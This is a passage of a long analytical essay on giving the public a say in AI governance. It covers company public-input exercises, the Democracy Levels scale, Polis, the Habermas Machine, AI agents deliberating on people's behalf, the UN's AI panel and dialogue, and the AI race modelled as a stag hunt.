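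The large number of interviews cannot correct for who took part. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who already found AI useful, and people who do not use AI can have different concerns. In a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, which the polling company YouGov carried out for Anthropic (2026), 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not use AI at all. The hospital's patients could have been selected for the survey, but they could take part in the interviews only if they used Claude.

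Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The most specific result it announced was another study of whether Claude improves its users' wellbeing over time.

### How much power did the public get?

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. The table applies the scale to rules on what a model may tell people about security flaws.

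| Level | Who has the power | How the rules would come about | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Staff write them | Anthropic's 2026 constitution |
| L1 | The public informs the company | A panel makes suggestions, and staff use them as they see fit | The 2023 public constitution, OpenAI's survey, Meta's forums, the joint forum |
| L2 | The public writes the decision, but the company can veto it | A panel's rules take effect unless the company rejects them by a procedure fixed in advance | None of these exercises |
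| L3 | The public's decision is binding | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible and legal | None of these exercises |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically | A new panel meets whenever the company is about to release a stronger model | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| L5 | The public process also governs itself | Public bodies decide when panels meet and how they work, and check one another | None of these exercises |

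Ovadya and colleagues place the public constitution and Meta's forums at L1. By their definitions, the joint forum belongs there too. OpenAI's survey may also belong there, though this is less clear because its participants never discussed anything together. Anthropic's interviews and opinion survey did not ask people to reach a decision together, and OpenAI's grants only paid for research, so these left the companies at L0. Anthropic could have reached L2 in 2023 by setting rules in advance for how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it could reject them.

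The Oversight Board, which rules on whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts, shows that a company can bind itself. But its members do not represent the public, and its advice on Meta's general policies is not binding. A high level therefore says little about how democratic a process is, and a company could do harm by binding itself to a badly informed vote. Ovadya and colleagues add three groups of tests to deal with this:

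- **Process quality:** whether the participants represent the population, know the important facts, have time to think and reach a usable decision, and whether the process can resist manipulation and outsiders can follow it.
- **Delegation:** whether the company has promised to act on the decision, can fit it into its work, and can bind itself legally and technically.
- **Trust:** whether people know about the process, are willing to take part and accept the result, and whether anyone outside can hold the company to its promise.

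The joint forum does fairly well on process quality because participants heard from experts and discussed what they had heard. It does badly on delegation because the companies announced no commitment to act on the results. The scale makes such differences easy to see, but its authors have a stake in the field. Two worked at Meta, and the lead author's organisation promotes democratic processes for AI.

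### Who sets the agenda

DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that the companies set the agenda and make the final decisions. The evidence supports both complaints. OpenAI selected the requests that participants judged, and Anthropic's researchers dropped ideas they could not implement with their training method. Afterwards, each company chose which results to use.

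A company may have good reasons to reject what the public asks for. Tailored political messages could do serious harm, and OpenAI pointed out that its survey participants had judged single answers without considering the effects of millions of them. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way. A citizens' panel could have heard from election officials about the danger before giving an opinion, which OpenAI would then have found harder to dismiss.

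Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. This was a reasonable defence of the first experiments in 2023, but it weakens the longer companies stay at L1. Anthropic gave the public a smaller part in its 2026 constitution than in its earlier experiment.

### One model and one list of principles

Moats and Ganguly criticise the exercises for assuming that everyone will use one model and that one set of abstract principles can govern it. Abstract principles make agreement look easier than it is. Participants in Anthropic's exercise agreed about most statements, but few people would vote against respect or honesty. Huang and colleagues admit that they did not ask what the model should do when principles conflict, and left that to the model. For example, if a stranger asks how to break into an old hospital scanner, being helpful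 and preventing harm require different answers.

OpenAI's survey partly avoids this problem because people judged actual answers. The criteria for the question about Senegal show how quickly agreement can disappear. OpenAI says it could eventually offer several sets of default behaviour for people with different values. Participants in the joint forum similarly preferred agents that adapt to their users' culture.

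Jessica Dai, a researcher who organised a meeting on public feedback at Berkeley in August 2026, argues in *Who is the public?* (2026) that people have important things to say about what AI has done to them. She argues that researchers could turn those reports into tests of AI systems. Decision-makers already pay attention to test results, so such tests might influence them more than another list of principles. But the approach only works for harms that somebody has already experienced.

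Offering several models works well for disagreements about tone, politics or religion, but not when one person's choice endangers another. If every user could choose how much help a model gave them with breaking into computers, hospital patients could be harmed by the choices of the most reckless users. Ovadya and colleagues likewise would leave most choices to individual users and reserve collective decisions mainly for choices that affect other people or society as a whole.

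### Why not leave it to governments?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes a lot of time and money, can overlook moral problems, and duplicates the work of existing institutions. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

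Ovadya and colleagues respond to the claim that governments should simply regulate by arguing that companies are closer to the facts and can act sooner, that some governments are undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. These are good reasons to want something in addition to national laws, but weaker reasons to let companies run it, because a company can cancel a forum whenever the results become inconvenient, while a government cannot so easily cancel an election.

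Americans' views give some support to both sides. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use it, the lowest figure for any institution. But only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to decide, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts, the highest figure. When asked to pick three ways to make AI benefit humanity, respondents most often chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47 per cent), which would rely on existing courts.

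A regulator could also combine the two approaches by asking a citizens' panel about an AI model while remaining answerable to parliament, since the Democracy Levels apply to regulators as well as companies. Britain did something like this for mitochondrial donation, when the HFEA consulted the public before parliament voted. A regulator's panel would meet Himmelreich's concern about duplication better than a company forum, though it would still take time and money.

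### Giving the public more power

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when they cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Releasing the AI model meets all three conditions for the hospital's patients. Ovadya and colleagues also give the example of deciding what safety standard a powerful model must meet before its release.

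The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes Public Constitutional AI, a stronger version of the 2023 experiment. Ordinary citizens and other groups would deliberate on the principles for AI systems, so that the constitution would have the public's authority. "AI courts" would apply the principles to particular cases, and developers would use the rulings as training examples. For instance, a court could decide how a model should respond to the stranger with questions about the hospital scanner.

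The courts Abiri proposes are a good answer to the complaint about abstract principles, because they would settle conflicts that a list of principles leaves open. They would need judges whom the companies did not choose and a law requiring companies to follow their rulings. Even then, a constitution covers only how a model should behave, not whether the company should build it, and it offers little protection once anyone can download the weights and train the model to ignore it.

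Kevin Frazier, also a legal scholar, has proposed a council of 100 members. Unlike a constitution, a council could discuss a particular release. Its power would depend mainly on whether the company could overrule it. The council would be at L1, like the forums, if the company only had to listen; at L2 if the company could reject its decisions only by a procedure fixed in advance; and at L3 if its decisions were binding.

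Any such body would need information that companies keep secret, such as how well an unreleased model finds security flaws. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a possible way around this, in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf and could use private information that a company cannot show to the people themselves. In a study of 746 people, participants thought this approach fairer than giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part in person.

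In the experiments, an agent told to write at greater length or cooperate less could move a policy further towards its owner's wishes. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent could therefore get more than an equal say.

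## Can AI systems help large numbers of people deliberate?

Anthropic's interviews reached more than 80,000 people, but the participants couldn't respond to each other. Members of a citizens' panel can argue with each other, but a panel rarely has more than about 200 members. James Fishkin describes a three-way conflict between including everyone, giving everyone equal influence, and having people think carefully about the issue. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that language models might ease this conflict because they can process far more opinions than a human mediator.

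Some existing tools only sort people's votes. Others write statements on behalf of a group, or even argue on behalf of someone absent.

### Mapping opinions

Polis, the website that Anthropic used for its public constitution, gives software the smallest role. Participants vote on one short statement at a time and can add their own, but they cannot reply to each other. The software places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and looks for groups. It then picks out statements that people both inside and outside each group would probably approve. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this "group informed consensus". As in Anthropic's exercise, this keeps a large group from simply outvoting a small one.

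The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where a public consultation process called vTaiwan used it in discussing how to regulate Uber. Most exercises are fairly small. When vTaiwan consulted people about AI regulation in December 2024, 104 voted online and 44 came to a workshop, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 332 participants, after excluding conversations with fewer than 100 voters. The largest, run by a German left-wing movement, had more than 33,000.

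The groups that Polis reports depend partly on how the software calculates them, though organisers and journalists often present them as a discovery about the public. Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the order of the votes can matter. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, though neither number is necessarily right. Polis also considers only two to five groups, so it may divide people who broadly agree. The vTaiwan discussion of AI produced five groups, the most that Polis could have reported.

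The organisers of a Polis conversation can steer it. They wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. In about half of the conversations, nobody could vote on a new statement until a moderator had approved it, and participants never learned whether a moderator had rejected theirs. The developers also influence what people see, through the formula that chooses the next statement. A statement that everyone supported is 961 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposed, if each has 30 votes and they divide the groups equally. This helps Polis find agreement, but few people may see an unpopular objection. A programming error switched the formula off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the same consultation could have shown people different statements in different years.

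The French philosopher Bernard Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, writes that most such platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". This criticism is fair to Polis when organisers use it alone, because participants never have to give reasons or respond to other people's, but less fair when they use it to prepare a discussion. For example, Austria's 2022 climate assembly met over six weekends while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into it.

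### Five statements for 100 people

Polis can only choose among statements that somebody has written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, had a language model write new ones and proved a guarantee about whom the statements would represent. (Social choice theory is the mathematics of voting.)

If 100 people get five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose all the members of a group of 20 would rate some possible statement at least "very well" as a summary of their views. The process must then assign at least one of them a statement they rate that highly. The others might get statements they rate lower, so this is slightly weaker than guaranteeing a statement to any 20 people who agree.

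The process repeats two steps. The model writes the statement that would best suit some 20 of the remaining people, judged by the least satisfied of the 20. The process then assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside. Suppose that 45 people want to release the AI model now, 30 want to wait until hospitals have repaired their computers, and 25 never want it released:

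| Round | People left | Statement | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Release it now | 20 of the 45 who want a release |
| 2 | 80 | Release it now, perhaps for a different reason | Another 20 of the 45 |
| 3 | 60 | Wait for the hospitals | 20 of the 30 who want to wait |
| 4 | 40 | Never release it | 20 of the 25 opponents |
| 5 | 20 | A compromise, such as a trial with a few hundred users | The remaining 5, 10 and 5 |

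If the five most popular statements won, the 45 supporters could take all five places. Giving each view one statement would instead make the 25 opponents look as numerous as the supporters. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), therefore requires that each opinion get space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

The proof assumes that the model can predict perfectly how much each person will like a statement. To test this, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion and had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict ratings it had not seen. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately in practice.

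The researchers then produced five short statements and showed them to another 100 people, matching 20 people to each statement. Of these 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it less than "well". This shows that most people could recognise their own view in one of the statements, but not that they would accept the other four.

A model can't process a whole country's opinions at once. If people's opinions follow some pattern, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population. But the sample size the proof requires grows at least with the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to ten would take at least 16 times as many people.

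Legislators would learn from the five statements that a quarter of the group opposes any release, but they would still have to decide what to do about that disagreement.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that tries to find one statement a whole group can accept. They named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under fair conditions could reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five:

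1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. **Drafts.** A language model writes many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election.
3. **Rankings.** The members see the drafts that did best and rank them for themselves.
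4. **Critiques.** Each member criticises the winning draft in writing. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the members rank those too.
5. **Final choice.** The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other.

In 75 groups, a sixth person also wrote a statement as a human mediator. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and in this test they could not revise their statements after hearing critiques. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The result shows that the machine can write a mediator's statements about as well as a briefly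 trained amateur, and much faster.

Groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups seem to have converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation in general, rather than AI, probably caused the convergence.

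In a further trial, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population met online for three one-hour sessions without hearing from experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused such shifts. That is reassuring, but it covers only one system in one country. The participants could also still have been agreeing on something false, because the machine does not check facts.

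### Is agreement the right goal?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want discussions designed to produce consensus. A system that searches for statements people will endorse may steer them away from a disagreement they ought to have. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can report a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This is a good answer if the statement makes clear who disagrees about what. But the machine is trained to produce statements people approve of, and people can also approve of a vague one.

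It therefore matters whether such systems hide dissent. In the British groups, people with minority views made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Ordinary AI summaries, by contrast, underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the comments, according to a 2025 study by Zhu and others cited in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). The critique round probably explains much of the difference, because dissenters can object to omissions before the text is final.

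Objecting is easier in a group of five than in a crowd. Nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine works with hundreds of people, and its developers worry that it would produce bland statements at that scale. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every stage.

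The seating could change the result. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents oppose any release of the AI model. If two of them sit at each of the 100 tables and every table's statement leaves them out, their view will be missing from everything the machine processes at the next stage. If they fill 20 tables of their own, 20 statements will express it. Random seating would prevent manipulation, but it would also scatter the minority. The five-statement method handles this case better, because 200 people in 1,000 are entitled to one of the five statements.

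The organisers also choose how the machine counts the predicted votes. An earlier version could maximise either the group's average approval or the approval of its least satisfied member, and these rules can produce different statements from the same opinions. The predictions may also be worse for people who write in non-standard English. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues suggests showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct any errors, which would make both problems easier to notice.

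*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. On most subjects, organisers can treat this as another imbalance to correct with quotas. But in a discussion about AI itself, it would keep away many of the people whose objections the organisers most need to hear.

### Agents that deliberate for people

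A mediator saves the organisers' time more than the participants'. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An agent could do this for them. In the Google DeepMind study of 746 Americans by Prabhu and others, participants divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each tried three methods in random order:

| Method | What the participant did | Who wrote the policy | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
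|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Argued with four AI agents that played other people | An AI writer, after each round | 7.6 |
| Being represented | Gave an interview to an agent, which then argued with the others | An AI writer, after each round | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview | The same AI that interviewed them, with no discussion | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves, but the researchers report that being represented closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each method. The averages in the table, which come from a direct comparison at the end, give a lower figure of 53 per cent (0.8 / 1.5).

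Even people who took part "directly" had no other humans to talk to. When asked how being represented would compare with a discussion among people, participants were evenly divided, but none had tried such a discussion in the study. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer having a representative to having one AI decide everything, which is a low standard.

The researchers tested what gives an agent influence in 5,947 discussions where agents represented simulated people. An agent could move the budget further towards its owner's wishes by writing longer messages, cooperating less, asking for specific amounts or speaking later in the round. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those based on Mistral's model had the least. In a public consultation, people who could afford a better model would therefore have an advantage.

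Rules could limit some of these advantages, for example by capping the length of messages and giving everyone the same model. But agents built on the same model could agree with each other more than the people they represent do. Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agents told to argue for different political positions drift towards the model's own leanings as a debate goes on. Enríquez and colleagues report that models' values most resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

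Something like this may have happened in the first version of the experiment, in which agents wrote rules for swarms of AI systems. All 1,000 discussions ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched the task to dividing a budget because more money for one priority leaves less for the others, so disagreement is harder to avoid. One human participant later complained that "my agent was steamrolled". Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more satisfied with being represented, so companies selling such agents would have a reason to make them less cooperative.

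### Do the losers accept the decision?

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people accept a decision that goes against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. The 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, could explore a chart showing how much other people probably supported each proposal, and hear those people describe their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

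People who saw the chart trusted the process more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood the decision better. They were also more willing to comply with it, but this effect was about half as large and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The interview made people feel heard but had little other effect.

The chart also helped least among people who had given an interview, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more into the process and took defeat harder. One of them said that when a vote went the right way, "they must have listened", but that a loss would have felt like not being heard. People who take part in a real consultation, whose trust a government might most want to raise, have also put something into it, so they may react the same way.

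The decisions were simulated and did not affect anyone's wages. To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers showed each one profiles mostly of people who disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. Trust rose even though everyone lost. A government could use the same technique to make an unpopular decision look popular, so a rise in trust is not evidence that a process deserves it. An independent body would have to check that the profiles represent the people who took part.

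### Should language models stay out of formal decisions?

Lazar and Manuali argued in 2024 that language models should be kept away from formal democratic decisions but can still be useful in the wider public debate, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to help with deliberation on a large scale, accept this limit. They would let AI translate, summarise, sort opinions and ask people to explain their reasoning, but not reach conclusions for them. They think much of the value of deliberation comes from the effort of understanding other people, which an AI agent cannot make on someone's behalf.

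They also distinguish between finding agreement in what people have written and generating a statement for people to agree on, which they fear could replace human deliberation. By this test, Polis is acceptable and the Habermas Machine is doubtful. The test is sensible but overlooks who controls the result. A Polis organiser can influence it through the choice of statements, while members of a Habermas Machine group can criticise the text and vote on it. Whether people can see and reject what the machine produces seems at least as important as who wrote the first draft.

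The boundary around formal decisions is also hard to draw. Suppose a regulator must consider public comments before it permits the release of the AI model, and receives 15,000 of them. If officials read only a five-page AI summary, the system that wrote it has influenced a formal decision without having a vote. Micah Weinberg's 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives a similar invented example in which the summary makes a real split look like agreement, and neither the participants nor the organisers can easily tell.

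Micah Weinberg proposes showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes. He also proposes that independent testers check that a tool preserves rare and dissenting views before any public body uses it. No international standard requires this, although such norms exist for election technology. Public bodies often lack the staff to inspect the tools they buy, and a few private companies control most of these tools. In a consultation on the AI model, the company that wants to release it might own the system that summarises the public's objections.

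## Who could decide for the whole world, and quickly enough?

Even if a national regulator read every comment on the AI model, it could still miss the views of most people the model might harm. A model that finds security flaws can endanger hospitals anywhere, but most of the companies building the strongest models are in the United States and China. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI recently said people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this. American officials could overrule him, but patients in Kenya or Peru did not elect those officials either. The all-affected principle would give these patients a say.

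A worldwide process would also have to be fast. The French climate convention took about nine months to write its proposals. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that evaluators at METR have found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is doing more of the work. An assembly that spent nine months on one of these models might well report after the company had replaced it.

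### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Countries adopted it by consensus, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them, aiming for balance between women and men and among world regions. They must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

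The UN's AI panel publishes a review of existing research every year. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports, partly because governments help to choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the AI panel too, but richer countries refused. The AI panel is therefore quicker and more independent, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

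The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and yearly reports only partly solve it.

The panel can only persuade, so its reputation matters a great deal. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. According to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), the British newspaper Byline Times found in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not prove that the panel's findings are biased. Industry pays for so much AI research that it would be hard to find 40 leading experts with no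 connection to it.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaign groups. About 1,500 delegates attended the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the Chinese news site NBD's *First Global Dialogue on AI Governance Held in Geneva* (2026). Its topics were AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said AI was too consequential for a few people to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

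Many countries would struggle to check an AI company's claims even if they had the right to. Song Haitao, a panel member who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. Wang and Chen (2026), in the Chinese-language *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System*, report his remarks and add that the next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

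Neither body can make a binding rule or stop a company from releasing a model, and both deal only with non-military AI.

### A campaign for a citizens' track

The delegates in Geneva spoke for governments and organisations. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants ordinary people's deliberations to inform such meetings. About thirty organisations support it, including Missions Publiques. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, runs it for now. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for local groups to organise their own assemblies on AI.

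The campaign's main proposal, according to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is for "docking points", places in the official process where negotiators would have to hear and consider what the assemblies say. The campaign hopes to create them at the UN Dialogue and at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. This is sensible, because governments have often ignored panels that had no fixed place in a decision. But the UN has not given the campaign an official role. And because local groups would choose the members of their own assemblies, the results could be hard to compare. The campaign also claims that public participation breaks deadlocks between governments, but the record of citizens' panels does not yet support this at the international level.

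### What would make a global decision legitimate?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that AI governance should be judged by whether it meets a democratic minimum, as well as by whether it prevents harm and spreads benefits. Meeting that minimum means roughly that the people it governs can take part in the decisions as equals. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short. In a separate commentary, they argue that technology companies can make AI governance more open and accountable but lack the authority to make it democratic.

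By this standard, the UN's scientific panel needs little democratic authority because it only gives advice, while a world regulator that could stop a training run would need far more. The Dialogue is open to every government, but many of them never face a free election, and most elected ones have not asked their voters about AI.

A strict standard can also protect the status quo. If only a democratic body may restrain AI companies, and the world has no such body, the companies will go on deciding. An imperfect agreement between governments could still be an improvement, because the companies' decisions fall even further short of the democratic minimum.

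### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, who wants to give citizens' panels real power, proposed a way to start quickly in August 2026. She would prefer years of meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. But she doubts there is enough time, so Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests a process in three tiers, each of which could correct the one before:

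| Tier | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation through AI platforms | Possibly hundreds of millions of users, who answer a chatbot's questions | A short draft of what people want AI to do and never do, within months |
| Online deliberation | People from many countries, who talk to each other with AI facilitators | A fuller text, with reasons that people have checked |
| Assemblies | National and local citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, then a global assembly | A final version that confirms, changes or replaces the earlier ones |

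The platforms would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month, and Landemore points out that no government has ever been able to put the same question to so many people in one week. Meta has already tried online deliberation, in a 2022 forum organised with Stanford where nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the problem of bullying in virtual reality.

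Landemore admits that a text drawn from chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. The comparison is not very reassuring, because women in many countries had to campaign for generations to get the vote, and the people left out of the AI consultation might not have that long.

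The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any country. She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that their disagreements are recorded, and reporting the results by region. People in Africa and India, for example, may care more about development and control over their own data, and Western users more about privacy. But the models could still share a bias, and the companies would control all of them.

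She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it and governments would lose standing if they ignored it. She also expects that countries that refuse to take part would miss out on joint safety research and on deals to supply computer chips. That threat would work against a small country but have little effect on the United States, since many other countries depend on American chips and AI models.

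The plan's weakest part is that it relies on the heads of AI companies to start a process meant to limit them. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the result. But a company that disliked the first draft could end the process there, as it can with its own forums. The plan would be more convincing if an independent body wrote the questions and published the answers, and the companies supplied only the technology.

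### What the Global Assembly achieved

The last tier has already been tried on a small scale. In autumn 2021 the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis brought together 100 people from around the world. The organisers picked 100 places by a lottery that favoured densely populated areas. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose the members so that the group roughly matched the world's population. They met online over several weeks, with interpreters, and many needed help getting a working internet connection.

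The assembly wrote a *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* and presented it at that year's climate summit in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, publicly supported the project. But the negotiators had no duty to respond, and it is hard to find anything in the summit's agreement that came from the declaration.

The experiment showed that a group chosen by lot from the whole world can meet, understand each other and agree on a text, but not that governments would pay attention. Climate change was also an easier subject than AI in one respect, because scientists had been assessing it for governments since 1988, whereas the UN's AI panel has only just begun.

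Supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and other countries. Patel and Wilson (2025), who both work on the project, wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the assembly would deal with climate change first and that it planned to start on AI in early 2026. None of its named government backers is home to a leading AI company, so it would still have to win over the countries where those companies are based.

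### The race as a stag hunt

An assembly would be more useful if it could help rival countries slow down together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that it could. The heads of several AI companies had just called for a slower pace but kept racing. The companies say that China will win if they slow down, and each government fears that the other will pull ahead. Landemore and Tang think that ending the race between countries would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

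Landemore and Tang compare such races to a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only for fear that another will. Many people instead regard such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

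Some invented numbers show how much trust this requires. Suppose two countries each choose between pacing, which means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe, and racing. If both pace, each gets 4. A country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that paces alone gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from pacing and 3 from racing, so pacing is the better choice only if *p* is above 75 per cent. Two countries that trust each other that much have no reason to cheat, but if both have less trust, they will race, even though both would prefer the slower outcome.

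Trust becomes harder to build as the number of players grows. If five companies must all pace their work, each has to be more than 75 per cent sure that all four rivals will do so. If the rivals decide independently, each company has to be about 93 per cent sure of each rival (0.93^4 ≈ 0.75).

The result also depends heavily on the payoffs:

| Situation | Both pace | Race while the rival paces | Both race | Pace while the rival races | Trust needed |
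|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Over 75% |
| A race between two is very dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Inspectors catch cheating early | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Over 50% |
| The lead is worth more than safety | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | No amount is enough |

In the third case, a country that discovers its rival is cheating can start racing again before it has fallen far behind, so inspection helps even if it doesn't make the rival more honest. The last case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gains by racing even if it can fully trust its rival not to.

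### Does the race have that form?

The stag hunt plausibly describes the companies' situation. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter now signed by 1,386 AI company employees, complains of intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. People who would race anyway have little reason to complain about that. A national law could also hold all the companies in one country to the same pace, without requiring them to trust one another.

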